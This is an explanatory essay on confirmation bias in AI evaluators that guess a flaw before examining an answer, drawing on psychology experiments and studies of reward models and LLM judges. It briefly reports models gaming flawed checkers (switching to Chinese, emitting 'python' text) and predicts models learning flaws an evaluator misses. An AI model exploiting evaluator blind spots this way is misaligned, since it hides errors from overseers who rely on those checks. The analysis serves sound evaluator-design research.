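# Confirmation bias in AI evaluators that guess the flaw first

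## How a guess-first evaluator works and what could go wrong

AI developers increasingly rely on evaluators, which are models that score, rank or judge another model's output. That output might be an essay, a proof, a program, or the record of a long task that an AI agent carried out with tools. Human graders cannot keep up with the volume, and only an expert can follow some of the work. Most evaluators read an answer and give a verdict. A guess-first evaluator names likely flaws before it examines the answer closely, then uses those guesses to direct the examination.

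Guessing the flaw first is attractive because a careful look at the likely weak spot should catch more than a quick look at everything. But people who hold a hypothesis tend to find support for it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Similarly, an evaluator that has just written down a suspicion could report the suspected flaw even if it isn't there, and could overlook flaws elsewhere.

### What evaluators do, and why their errors spread

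A reward model is an evaluator whose judgements are used to train another model. Typically, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. A second model then writes answers, the reward model grades them, and a training algorithm makes the second model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that earned high grades. An LLM judge is a large language model that developers have prompted or trained to evaluate outputs. Some judges see only text, while others, such as those studied in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), can run code, query a database and inspect the files an agent left behind. The categories overlap because developers can use an LLM judge's verdicts as training rewards.

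In a one-off test, a wrong verdict costs one wrong grade. In training it can cost much more, because the model that learns from the verdicts also learns from the mistakes in them. An evaluator can raise a false alarm, which means reporting a flaw in work that does not have it, or it can fail to report a real flaw, which is a missed flaw. (Papers on training often name these errors from the answer's side, so that a rejected correct answer counts as a "false negative". That is the same event as a false alarm.)

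Suppose an evaluator randomly rejects 30 per cent of correct answers and accepts 20 per cent of incorrect ones. Correct answers then get the reward 70 per cent of the time and incorrect ones 20 per cent of the time, so the gap that drives learning shrinks from 1 to 0.5. In general the gap is J = 1 − a − m, where a is the rate at which the evaluator rejects correct answers and m is the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning while J stays above zero, though they can also lower the final result under a fixed training budget. Errors that follow a pattern are different because a model in training can learn to trigger or avoid the pattern.

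Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately built such patterns into a checker and used it to train two small models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version of the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. A model from the Qwen family learned to answer in Chinese, then kept improving at arithmetic. Another version accepted any output containing the word "python". Training with that version produced Python-like code with arbitrary results, and the share of correct answers fell almost to zero.

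Wrong acceptances did far more damage than wrong rejections in those runs, but that isn't enough evidence for a general rule. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on programming problems in which a small judge accepted most of the correct programs but still gave poor rewards. Each judge was used in only one run, so the comparison can't show which kind of error caused the problem. Gupta and Joshi conclude that what matters most is whether the model being trained can find the error and reproduce it.

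Most of this evidence concerns checkers that compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on it, not guess-first evaluators. But a guess about the flaw depends on how the answer looks, so the errors it causes are unlikely to be random. An evaluator that regularly mistook unusual but correct calculations for errors would probably teach a model to avoid unusual calculations.

### Three ways to reach a verdict

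The simplest evaluator takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score that covers accuracy, reasoning, safety, style and everything else. Nobody can tell from the score what the evaluator checked.

An evaluator can also write a critique first and then give a score or name a winner. This makes the verdict easier to inspect and often more robust. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Think Twice* that such evaluators still tend to spread their attention thinly across a broad list of criteria, and so miss subtle factual errors or local bugs. The paper calls this problem judgment diffusion.

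A guess-first evaluator reads the prompt and the answer, picks out a few places or qualities where failure seems likely, and writes a failure guess, its initial statement of where or how the answer may be wrong. It then returns to the answer, examines what the guess points to, and gives its verdict. NVIDIA's branch-and-rethink reward model, which Jiao and colleagues built, is the clearest example.

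A critique and a failure guess both come before the verdict, but the evaluator uses them differently. Given a prompt x and an answer y, an explain-then-score evaluator writes a critique c, then bases its verdict on x, y and c. A guess-first evaluator writes a guess g from x and y, then writes a fresh examination based on x, y and g that ends with the verdict. The guess therefore steers what the examination covers, even though it rests only on a first reading. A good examination can still reject the guess, and the important measure is how often it rejects guesses that are wrong.

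### Confirmation bias and its parts

Confirmation bias means seeking, weighing or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, distinguishes a motivated form, in which people defend beliefs they want to keep, from an unmotivated form, in which they treat evidence one-sidedly even with nothing at stake. The unmotivated form can by itself make an evaluator go wrong, whether or not the model cares about the guess it just wrote.

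Biased search concerns which evidence the evaluator looks for. People testing a hypothesis prefer to check cases where it predicts a yes (positive tests) rather than cases where it predicts a no (negative tests). Biased weighing concerns how the evaluator interprets the evidence it finds. Nickerson says people often notice that a finding fits the hypothesis but never consider how well it fits the alternative. The evaluator may also stop too early. According to one interpretation of the research that Nickerson reports, people generally need less evidence to accept a hypothesis than to reject it. Brown and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI judges, which they call under-investigation. A judge with a false note in its input searched less than it otherwise did and stopped at the first sign that agreed with the note.

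McKenzie's *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* defines confirmation bias more strictly, as testing or evaluating that systematically leaves too much confidence in the hypothesis. One-sided search does not have that result on its own, because someone who looks only for supporting evidence can allow for that when weighing it. Overconfidence comes from combinations, such as one-sided search with faulty weighing. Careful weighing can therefore stop an evaluator from accepting a false guess, but it cannot reveal a flaw in a passage that the evaluator never examined.

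The stages can fail separately in language models too. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models questions about fictional worlds, a small set of documents to search, and in some trials a wrong hypothesis from the user. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the wrong hypothesis cut accuracy by 43.5 percentage points, and the share of trials in which the search turned up any contrary document fell by 55.5 points. With Z.AI's GLM-5, accuracy fell by 21.2 points although contrary documents turned up just as often, so the loss arose later, in which documents the model opened or how it interpreted them. Three of Anthropic's models lost no accuracy. These figures can't be used to estimate how often an evaluator fails at each stage, because the models were answering questions rather than grading answers, and they didn't come up with the hypothesis themselves.

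### Anchoring, deference and harshness

An evaluator has anchored on a number if it sees a suggested score of 4 out of 10 and gives 5 where it would otherwise have given 8. This can happen without any hypothesis about a flaw, and the evaluator may never look for a flaw at all. Xiao and Yu use "anchoring" more loosely, for the influence of whichever document comes first in the search results, and they test it in separate trials. Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong candidate 26 percentage points more often when the document supporting it came first, yet it was one of the three models whose accuracy held up under a wrong hypothesis.

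Deference to authority is harder to separate from confirmation bias, partly because researchers use the same name for both. Brown and colleagues falsely told judges that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to theirs. They call the resulting reversals confirmation bias. But in most cases where either of two Claude judges reversed a correct verdict, the judge investigated about as much as before, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then gave the expert's verdict anyway. The judge's search for evidence and its interpretation of that evidence had not failed. A guess-first evaluator starts from its own suspicion rather than an expert's verdict, so it is unclear how much of this effect would appear.

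Some evaluators report faults readily, whatever they guessed. When an evaluator guesses that something is wrong, general harshness and confirmation bias push the verdict the same way, so researchers can't distinguish them by counting false alarms, but they might by checking where the false alarms occur. A harsh evaluator should report imaginary faults all over an answer, while one with confirmation bias should report them mostly where its guess pointed, and the faults should move when an experimenter changes the guess.

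### A suspicious calculation and a false citation

A user writes that a town of 50,000 people lost 20 per cent of its population in one decade and gained 25 per cent in the next, and asks whether the town has recovered and whether that is common. The answer correctly puts the population back at exactly 50,000, since 50,000 × 0.8 is 40,000 and 40,000 × 1.25 is 50,000. It also states that such recoveries are common, citing a journal article that does not exist.

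On a first reading, the calculation looks wrong because a loss of 20 percent and a gain of 25 percent do not seem to cancel out. The citation looks fine, with authors, a year and page numbers. So the evaluator writes a failure guess that the answer combines the percentages incorrectly.

Now comes the reread. Two multiplications would settle the matter. A biased search skips them and collects further signs of carelessness, for instance that the answer never gives the intermediate figure of 40,000. How much should that omission count? Take some invented numbers. The chance of an error stands at 30 per cent after the first reading, 60 per cent of wrong calculations leave out the intermediate figure, and so do 50 per cent of correct ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of an error should then rise to

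(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.34,

which is hardly a rise at all. An evaluator that registers only that the omission fits its guess might treat the error as all but certain. That is over-confirmation: accepting a failure guess more often or more confidently than the evidence warrants. If the evaluator stops there, it reports an arithmetic mistake that nobody made.

Meanwhile, the evaluator misses the problem with the citation. This is an unanticipated flaw, meaning a real flaw that none of the failure guesses covers. The list of possible guesses can make such misses more likely. The branch-and-rethink model's prompt puts calculation errors under "Computational Precision" and the reliability of sources under "Information Accuracy", and the model chooses one to three such headings. An evaluator that chose only "Computational Precision" would not be prompted to check the source.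 But it could choose both headings, and it can still see the whole answer during the reread, so it won't necessarily miss the flaw.

Suppose the evaluator also has to choose between this answer and another that shows the same calculation step by step and cites nothing. It correctly picks the second answer, because that one contains nothing made up. A test that counts only correct winners would record a success, even though the evaluator raised a false alarm and missed a flaw.

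### Two separate questions

A guess-first evaluator may confirm its guess too readily, and it may also miss flaws it did not guess. An evaluator can have either problem without the other. In the example, an evaluator that did the multiplications would drop its guess, but it could then pass the answer without noticing the false citation. Another might keep insisting that the arithmetic is wrong, yet read the rest carefully and notice that the cited article was invented.

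Lopsided errors of this general kind do occur. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0 per cent of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of correct ones. It would look excellent to anyone who checked only how many wrong answers it accepted. However, these error rates are for judging whole answers, without first guessing a flaw. No study appears to measure both kinds of error in an evaluator that tests its own guesses, so the evidence has to come from people, models doing related tasks, and evaluators that were given a suspected flaw by someone else.

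## Theory: when testing a guess misleads and when it helps

An evaluator that suspects one step of an answer can check that step or check the rest. Which check is more useful depends on how the suspicion relates to the truth, and the evaluator doesn't know that in advance. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that people's preference for positive tests is an error in some situations and good practice in others. Many psychologists had treated it as an error, partly because of a 1960 experiment in which Peter Wason asked people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers.

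### What each kind of test can refute

Klayman and Ha start with a set of cases, some of which have a property of interest. A guess is a claim about which cases have it. For an evaluator, the cases can be the steps of an answer, and the property can be containing an error. A positive test checks a step that the evaluator suspects, and it refutes the guess if the step is correct. A negative test checks a step that the evaluator considers sound, and it refutes the guess if the step is wrong. The table below applies the five relations between guess and truth to an answer with ten steps, and adds the case of an answer with no errors.

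| Relation | Suspected steps | Wrong steps | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute the guess? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess too narrow | 3 | 3 and 7 | No | Yes, at step 7 |
| Guess too broad | 3 and 4 | 3 | Yes, at step 4 | No |
| Overlapping | 3 and 4 | 4 and 7 | Yes, at step 3 | Yes, at step 7 |
| Disjoint | 3 | 7 | Yes, at step 3 | Yes, at step 7 |
| Identical | 3 | 3 | No | No |
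| No errors | 3 | None | Yes, at step 3 | No |

Refuting the guess here means showing that the suspected steps are not exactly the wrong ones. An evaluator that reports only that step 3 is wrong is correct in the first row, though it has still missed the error in step 7. (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, sort language models' guesses into the same five relations.)

Checking suspected steps can therefore expose a false alarm but not a missed flaw. In the example of the town's population, checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the cited article doesn't exist. Klayman and Ha suggest choosing the test according to which error does more harm. An employer who especially wants to avoid hiring someone incompetent should closely examine the applicants who seem competent. Doctors facing a serious infectious disease should re-examine people who tested negative.

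Telling an evaluator to try to disprove its guess is therefore ambiguous. It could mean checking the steps the evaluator thinks are fine, or checking whatever is most likely to prove the guess wrong. Klayman and Ha point to published debates in which researchers confused the two. If the suspected step is actually correct, the quickest way to disprove the guess is to check that step properly.

### Why the suspected step is often the best place to look

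Errors are usually rare, and that favours positive tests. Let p be the share of steps that are wrong, and assume that the evaluator suspects about the right number of steps. Klayman and Ha show that in this case

s = u × (1 − p) / p,

where s is the chance that a suspected step is actually correct and u is the chance that an unsuspected step is actually wrong. In other words, s and u are the chances that a positive test and a negative test will refute the guess. Take an answer with 20 steps, two of them wrong, and an evaluator that suspects two steps, one of them rightly. One of the two suspected steps is correct, so s is 0.5. One of the other 18 steps is wrong, so u is about 0.056. A positive test is nine times as likely to refute the guess.

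The advantage can disappear if the guess is much too narrow. If six of the 20 steps are wrong and the evaluator suspects only one of those six, a positive test cannot refute the guess, while a negative test has a 26 per cent chance of doing so. The evaluator also has few suspected steps to check. An astronomer with a theory about which stars have planets can always check another star, but an evaluator that suspects two steps runs out after two checks, and any error it hasn't found is in the other 18. The argument therefore supports checking the suspected steps first and then continuing to the others.

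A step that looks correct on rereading may still be wrong. Klayman and Ha extend the analysis to such cases by treating a refutation as evidence rather than proof. Positive tests keep their advantage as long as unavoidable errors are about equally common in positive and negative tests.

That analysis concerns one guess at a time, whereas an evaluator may have to choose among many possible flaws. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, studied this problem using a version of twenty questions in which the player has to identify a rule. A yes-or-no question is most informative when half of the remaining possible rules predict a yes. With 32 equally likely rules, such a question leaves 16, whatever the answer. If only one rule predicts a yes, the question will most likely eliminate just that one. When most of the rules are specific,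 few of them will predict a yes to a random question. A player who can keep only a few rules in mind does better by asking about a case where those few predict a yes, because this brings the share of all remaining rules that predict a yes closer to half.

This argument holds only if the possibilities are specific, meaning that each predicts a yes in fewer than half of all cases on average. Navarro and Perfors argue that sensible categories tend to be specific, because it is easier to find a few things that closely resemble one another than to find many. They scored all 32,768 ways of picking a group out of 15 kinship terms by how much more the members resembled each other than they resembled the rest, and the groups with the best scores were small. Guesses about failures are probably specific too. For example, a suspicion about how an answer combines two percentages concerns only a small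 part of the answer.

The argument also requires that the player can't keep all the remaining possibilities in mind. A player who can should split them in half instead. People rarely can, but a language model can have a full list of headings in its prompt, as the branch-and-rethink model does. Such an evaluator might do better to start with a check that bears on many headings at once, such as solving the problem independently, than to test the flaw it most suspects.

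Austerweil and Griffiths (2011), in *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses*, prove that when each hypothesis makes exactly one prediction about the next event in a sequence, testing what one's current theory predicts is the best strategy both for gaining information and for having a chance of refuting the theory. The proof assumes that people predict events as Bayesian inference would and that they test the hypothesis they consider most probable, and four experiments supported those assumptions. A suspicion that a sum is wrong comes close to meeting the single-prediction condition, because a recalculation either gives the same result or doesn't, but a suspicion that an argument is careless does not, since a sound argument can easily contain something that looks careless.

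### How much apparent support should count

How much such signs should count depends on how often the evaluator would find them in sound work. The odds form of Bayes' rule makes this explicit:

P(flaw | support) / P(no flaw | support) = [P(flaw) / P(no flaw)] × [P(support | flaw) / P(support | no flaw)].

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, supporting evidence is as common in sound work as in flawed work, so finding it should not change the evaluator's confidence in the guess.

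In a hypothetical example, an evaluator suspects a flaw that has a 30 per cent probability of being real. If the flaw is real, searching for it turns up apparent support 90 per cent of the time. If it is not, the search still does so 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because a determined reader can often find an awkward phrase or a missing step. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the posterior odds are about 0.96. Even after finding support, the evaluator should give the flaw a probability of about 49 per cent, which is slightly less likely than not.

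Suppose the evaluator instead assumes that sound work would produce such support only 10 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio becomes 9 and the probability of a flaw is about 0.79. Out of 100 suspicions, 30 would be correct, and the evaluator would find support for 27 of them. It would also find support for 28 of the 70 wrong ones, because the correct figure is 40 per cent. If it reported every flaw it considered more likely than not, it would report all 55, including 28 false alarms. Using the correct figure, it would report none of them on this evidence and would have to look further.

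The mistake matters much less when the search finds nothing. The correct probability then falls to about 0.07, and the mistaken evaluator's falls to about 0.05. So an evaluator could be quite good at dropping guesses when it finds no support for them, and still accept far too many of the guesses it does find support for.

Positive testing does not cause this error. Klayman and Ha make the same point about experiments in which interviewers had to find out whether someone was an extrovert. The interviewers often chose to ask how the person would liven up a party, a question that introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way. Their mistake was treating an uninformative question as informative, and they could have avoided it while still using positive tests. Later studies found that people often chose to ask a suspected introvert "Are you shy?", a positive test whose answer does distinguish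 the two.

### Neglecting the alternative

Nickerson observed that people often fail to ask how well evidence fits the alternative, which psychologists call pseudodiagnosticity. In *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996) describe an experiment in which 65 advanced medical students had to decide which of two equally common diseases a patient had. The patient had a fever and a rash. The students learned that 84 per cent of people with disease A get a rash, and could uncover one more figure: the rate of rashes with disease B, of fever with disease A, or of fever with disease B. Only the rate of rashes with disease B completes a likelihood ratio. Each student did two such problems, and only 11 chose the completing figure both times.

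Doherty and colleagues told 155 psychology students that the two rates need not add up to 100 per cent, and showed them an example, so that they wouldn't assume they already knew the missing rate. Even so, only 45 chose the figure that completed the ratio, while 69 asked for more about the hypothesis they already had a figure for.

People do much better when they can see both rates. In other experiments that Doherty and colleagues review, people who were shown how common each feature was in both groups mostly asked about the features that best distinguished the groups. A prompt that asks an evaluator only for signs of the suspected flaw seems closer to the medical students' problem. Also asking how often sound answers show the same signs would at least draw attention to the missing rate, although a language model might not estimate it well.

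Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, dispute that the students chose badly. They argue that someone who wants the correct diagnosis should pick the figure most likely to improve the decision, which is not always the one that completes a ratio. In the medical problem, the rate of rashes with disease A is already high, so the rate with disease B would have to be even higher to change the decision, which is unlikely. The decision could change more easily if the rate of fever with disease A turned out to be low.

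If the two symptoms are independent and each hidden rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, uncovering the supposedly correct figure raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from about 63 to 64 per cent, while uncovering the rate of fever with disease A raises it to 68 per cent. If the first figure is 35 per cent instead of 84, uncovering the supposedly correct figure helps more. In an experiment that started from 35 per cent, most people did ask about the other hypothesis.

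Doherty and colleagues also found problems in which asking for more information about the same hypothesis is the best choice. In one, students had to decide whether a tree with oval, reddish leaves was a Canadian or an American birch, knowing that Canadian birches have oval leaves. Most asked about the colour of Canadian birch leaves rather than the shape of American ones. If the two species differ in leaf shape, colour or both, knowing the colour of Canadian birch leaves is enough to identify the tree.

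So these experiments don't establish that people search for evidence badly. But Crupi and colleagues accept Bayes' rule, under which an evaluator is wrong to treat evidence for a guessed flaw as strong when sound work would often produce it too. We can't tell from the experiments how often people make that mistake when they weigh evidence, let alone how often language models do.

### How often the guesses must cover the flaw

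How many flaws a guess-first evaluator misses depends largely on how often its guesses include the real flaw. The following model illustrates this with invented detection rates.

Each answer contains one flaw, and g is the chance that the evaluator's guesses cover it. A guess-first evaluator finds 90 per cent of covered flaws and 20 per cent of uncovered ones, since it can still notice things in passing. An evaluator that reads without any guesses finds 50 per cent of all flaws. The guess-first evaluator therefore finds a share of

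0.9g + 0.2(1 − g) = 0.2 + 0.7g,

which exceeds 0.5 only if g exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. It would find 69 per cent of flaws if g were 0.7, but only 34 per cent if g were 0.2.

The break-even point depends heavily on how many flaws the evaluator still notices outside its guesses. If it found 40 per cent of the flaws its guesses missed, guessing first would help whenever g exceeded 0.2. If it found none of them, g would have to exceed 0.56. Writing more guesses should raise g, but it would also spread the evaluator's attention more thinly, which is the problem Jiao and colleagues wanted to solve. The 90 per cent detection rate would probably fall as a result.

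False alarms make the requirement stricter. The gap in reward that drives learning is J = 1 − a − m, where a is the share of correct answers wrongly rejected and m is the share of incorrect answers wrongly accepted. Finding more flaws lowers m, but an evaluator that confirms its guesses too readily also has a higher a. If guessing first raised a by 15 percentage points, it would give a larger gap than undirected reading only if g exceeded 0.64.

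### How training could lower coverage

A developer might find that g is 0.7, conclude that guessing first works well, and use the evaluator to train a model. The training could then lower g. Among 100 flawed answers, 70 have flaws that the guesses cover, and the evaluator misses 7 of those. It misses 24 of the 30 with uncovered flaws. So 24 of the 31 flawed answers that earn the reward have uncovered flaws. If training made the flaws in the model's new answers resemble the flaws in those 31, g would fall to 0.23, well below the break-even point. With an evaluator that missed half of all flaws regardless of kind, g would stay at 0.7.

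This need not happen. Correct answers also earn the reward, so the model may learn to make fewer mistakes of every kind, and a low g matters less when few flaws remain. The outcome also depends on the model being able to find uncovered flaws by chance and reproduce them, the condition Gupta and Joshi emphasise. The model that switched to Chinese in Egashira and colleagues' experiment met a similar condition, but the gap in that checker was unusually simple.

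Developers could also lower g themselves. Klayman and Ha describe a university admissions panel that can see how the students it admits turn out, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. Because the panel discovers only its bad admissions, it may keep tightening its criteria. A developer who checks only the flaws an evaluator reports will likewise see false alarms but not missed flaws, and may respond by making the evaluator suspect fewer things, which lowers coverage as well. Checking a random sample of the answers the evaluator passed would reveal some of the missed flaws.

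No published experiment appears to have tracked g during training, so the fall remains a prediction. If it occurred, it would also weaken the case for positive testing. Navarro and Perfors assume that the possibilities a player has in mind are more or less a random sample of the plausible ones. Once a model has learned to avoid the flaws an evaluator usually suspects, its remaining flaws will mostly be ones the evaluator doesn't think of.

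## Laboratory experiments on how people test their guesses

The theory explains when testing a guess could mislead someone, but not how often it does. Psychologists have studied that question in people since 1960. Few of their experiments involve looking for faults in finished work, so they apply to guess-first evaluators only by analogy. The analogy is closest in experiments that made some people commit to a guess early and let others read on without one.

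### Wason's number rule

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, and asked them to discover it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and Wason said whether it fitted. Students were supposed to announce a rule only once they felt highly confident.

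Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos. One 19-year-old tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103. All three sets fitted the correct rule, so she announced that the numbers go up in twos. She then announced two more wrong rules and gave up after 45 minutes.

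The 22 students who were wrong tried fewer than four sets on average before announcing a rule, while the six who were right tried eight. Fifteen of the 22 never tried a set that conflicted with any reason they had given. Eighteen of the 22 announced a rule that included their reason for trying their first set.

More than half the time, students who were told their rule was wrong next tried a set that still fitted it. Three students announced the rejected rule again in different words. One said that the middle number is the average of the other two, and later gave the equivalent rule that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. Similarly, an evaluator could find that a suspected calculation is correct and then complain that it is "insufficiently justified".

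Much of this apparently strong evidence of bias depends on the rule Wason chose. Klayman and Ha pointed out that the students' guesses were narrower than the true rule, so no positive test could fail. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the 19-year-old's first set, 1, 3, 5, would have failed, and the same way of testing would have corrected her immediately.

Wason also scored each student by the ratio of sets that conflicted with their stated reasons to sets that agreed with them. The average was 1.79 for the students who were right the first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong. But the score compared each reason with every later set, including sets the student wrote after moving on to another idea, so a student who had a lot of ideas would score well without trying to disprove any of them. The difference in averages therefore doesn't show that trying to disprove a guess leads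 to the truth.

Wason acknowledged that some students may have assumed only one rule could fit, as in ordinary number puzzles. Ten of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule gave the correct one next. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), who gave a similar task to language models in *Failing to Falsify*, count 21 of the 29 students as having eventually found the rule. Many students could therefore change their minds once someone told them they were wrong, but an evaluator rereading an answer usually gets no such feedback.

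Later experimenters have repeatedly found that the first rule most people announce is wrong. The result is solid, but researchers disagree about what to call it. For evaluators, the experiment is mainly a warning about stopping too soon. The students' tests kept succeeding, so they stopped before discovering how much their guess left out, much as an evaluator might find one real error and never look for a second. The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because all but one of the kinds of wrong rule that students announced fit the numbers 2, 4, 6.

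### Choosing which questions to ask

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, studied how people search for evidence in a more natural setting. Participants chose interview questions from a list, including the one about livening up a party, to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. Those testing for introversion favoured questions such as what makes it hard to open up to others.

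These questions assume the person has the trait, so answering them can make someone seem to have it. When Snyder and Swann had people carry out the interviews, the strangers came across as having more of the trait the interviewer was testing for, partly because of the questions they were asked.

Trope and Bassok (1982), in *Confirmatory and Diagnosing Strategies in Social Information Gathering*, objected that the list had offered few good alternatives. They gave people questions that varied independently in how well the answer would separate the two possibilities and in whether a yes would support the hypothesis. People mostly chose the questions that separated the possibilities well, and whether a yes would support the hypothesis made much less difference.

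So the preference for leading questions depends heavily on which other questions are available. An evaluator's prompt largely determines which questions it asks, so this matters for the evaluator's design. An evaluator might do well when it asks "What is 40,000 × 1.25?" but badly when it asks where an answer handles the percentages carelessly. For many of the qualities that evaluators judge, such as clarity or tone, there is no question as definite as the multiplication.

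Part of Snyder and Swann's result doesn't carry over to an evaluator reading a finished essay, because questions can lead a person being interviewed but can't change a text. The evaluator can still bias its own reading by treating the text as a reply to a loaded question.

### How an early favourite affects later evidence

Asking good questions doesn't help people who misjudge the answers. J. Edward Russo and colleagues have studied this kind of misjudgment since the 1990s, in experiments where people had no reason to prefer either side.

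In *The Distortion of Information During Decisions* (1996), Russo, Medvec and Meloy asked people to choose between two options, such as two restaurants, while learning about one feature at a time. After each feature, people rated how strongly it favoured either option and said which option was ahead. Other people, who had no favourite, rated the features to provide a baseline. Compared with that baseline, the choosers rated new information as more favourable to whichever option was already ahead. Russo and colleagues call this predecisional distortion, because it happens before anyone has a decision to defend.

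The distortion is the gap between a person's rating and the baseline group's, measured in the direction of the person's favourite. Suppose the baseline group rates a feature 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly favours A) to 9 (strongly favours B). If people leaning towards A rate it 4.4 and people leaning towards B rate it 5.6, the distortion is 0.6 in both groups.

Small distortions can add up. Suppose someone thinks A is twice as likely as B to be the better choice, and then reads four features that favour neither. The odds should stay at 2 to 1. If they read each feature as favouring A by 1.3 to 1, the odds become 2 × 1.3⁴, or about 5.7 to 1, and their confidence rises from 67 to 85 per cent without any new evidence. A guess-first evaluator that examined four neutral passages this way could conclude that the flaw it guessed is real, even though none of the passages supported it.

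It is sometimes reasonable to interpret new evidence in light of old. If nine thermometers read 0°C and a tenth reads 30°C, it's sensible to suspect the tenth. But this works only when the earlier evidence bears on whether the new evidence is reliable. Knowing that a restaurant has good food, for example, is no reason to doubt a report that its parking is bad.

Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006) showed in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* that people chose the weaker option more often when the information favouring it came first and made it the early favourite. Outside consumer choices, Carlson and Russo (2001) and Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, found that mock jurors' early leanings affected how they read later evidence. Distortion by an early favourite is among the best-replicated effects in this line of research.

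In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues used a task meant to resemble the work of investigators and intelligence analysts, with more evidence than most laboratory tasks. People gave more weight to evidence that confirmed what they believed, but their beliefs did not affect whether they classed a piece of evidence as confirming. If an evaluator behaved this way, it could mention everything in an answer's favour and still reach the wrong verdict because it gave those points too little weight. Checking its written examination for omissions would not reveal the error.

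### Guessing from a blurred picture

In Russo's experiments, people's early leanings were based on accurate information. But a guess-first evaluator guesses after a quick first reading, in which it may have missed or misunderstood something. Bruner and Potter studied a similar problem with pictures in *Interference in Visual Recognition* (1964).

In one experiment, adults watched photographs of ordinary things slowly come into focus. Some people started with a very blurred picture and others with a slightly blurred one, but the focusing stopped at the same point for everybody. People who had started with more blur were less likely to recognise the picture at that point, even though they were looking at the same image as everyone else and had seen more of the sequence. Looking at the blur for longer also made recognition harder.

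Bruner and Potter's explanation was that people form wrong guesses from poor information and then find them hard to reject. To take an invented example, someone who has decided that a brown smudge is a dog goes on seeing a dog for a while after the picture is clear enough to show a heap of earth. The participants had no one to persuade and nothing to gain from sticking to their guesses.

This suggests that a poor first look can leave someone worse off than no first look, and that a better second look doesn't fully repair the damage. If the same is true of AI evaluators, guessing early could harm their judgments. The quality of the first reading would also matter a great deal, so an evaluator that guessed after a careful reading might avoid most of the problem.

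Bruner and Potter varied how blurred the pictures were but did not control whether people guessed. They inferred that wrong guesses interfered with recognition, and attributed only part of the interference to them. Snodgrass and Hirshman found the same kind of interference in 1991 using pictures with pieces missing, so there is little doubt about the effect, but its cause is less certain. A degraded image might interfere with recognition through visual processes that involve no deliberate guess, and a language model has no equivalent of those processes. An experiment that isolates the effect of guessing has to control who guesses.

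### Naming a suspect before reading on

In *Prime Suspect* (2009), Barbara O'Brien gave people a mock police file. Some named a suspect partway through, and others read on without naming anyone. Of all the experiments on people, this comes closest to comparing an AI evaluator that guesses the flaw first with an ordinary one.

*Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009), a companion article about two further experiments, describes the materials in detail. The file documents a fatal shooting and includes interviews with 22 witnesses, ballistics reports and photographic line-ups. Early on, the evidence points to a man named Bill Briggs. The victim had fired him some months before, he has no alibi, and a shop assistant hesitantly identifies him as someone who bought cigarettes three blocks from the house 15 minutes before the shooting. Everyone else with a plausible motive has an alibi.

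Then the case becomes less clear. Police find an unregistered gun of the right calibre in Briggs's flat. But they also learn that the shooting probably happened an hour later than they thought, which weakens several alibis and makes the cigarettes much less relevant. The victim's nephew, it turns out, has a gambling problem and stands to inherit half of a large fortune. Someone who doesn't look like Briggs tries to pawn items similar to those missing from the house.

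O'Brien measured bias in several ways:

- People chose the three most promising lines of investigation from a list of 25, of which eight focused on Briggs.
- They chose four further police reports to read out of eight, three of them about Briggs.
- They explained what they made of awkward evidence, such as the shop assistant's memory of a goatee, which Briggs never had.
- They answered 36 true-or-false questions testing whether they remembered incriminating facts better than exonerating ones.
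- They gave their opinions on general matters, such as how reliable line-ups are, both before and after reading the file.

The last measure can reveal someone adjusting their standards of evidence to fit the suspect. An evaluator might do this too. For instance, it might begin to suspect the arithmetic and only then decide that good answers always show intermediate steps.

In the first experiment in *Prime Suspect*, with a little over 100 people, those who named a suspect early showed more bias towards that suspect than those who did not. The blog post *The Butler Did It, of Course!* summarises an earlier version of the research, which had a similar result. Almost everyone who had to name a suspect halfway through chose the obvious one, and they still tended to suspect that person at the end, after a stronger suspect had emerged.

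Readers who named nobody had presumably also noticed that Briggs looked guilty, so the groups differed in whether they said so. This gives some support to the comparison with evaluators, because an ordinary evaluator may also form a suspicion while reading, and the guess-first design makes it write the suspicion down.

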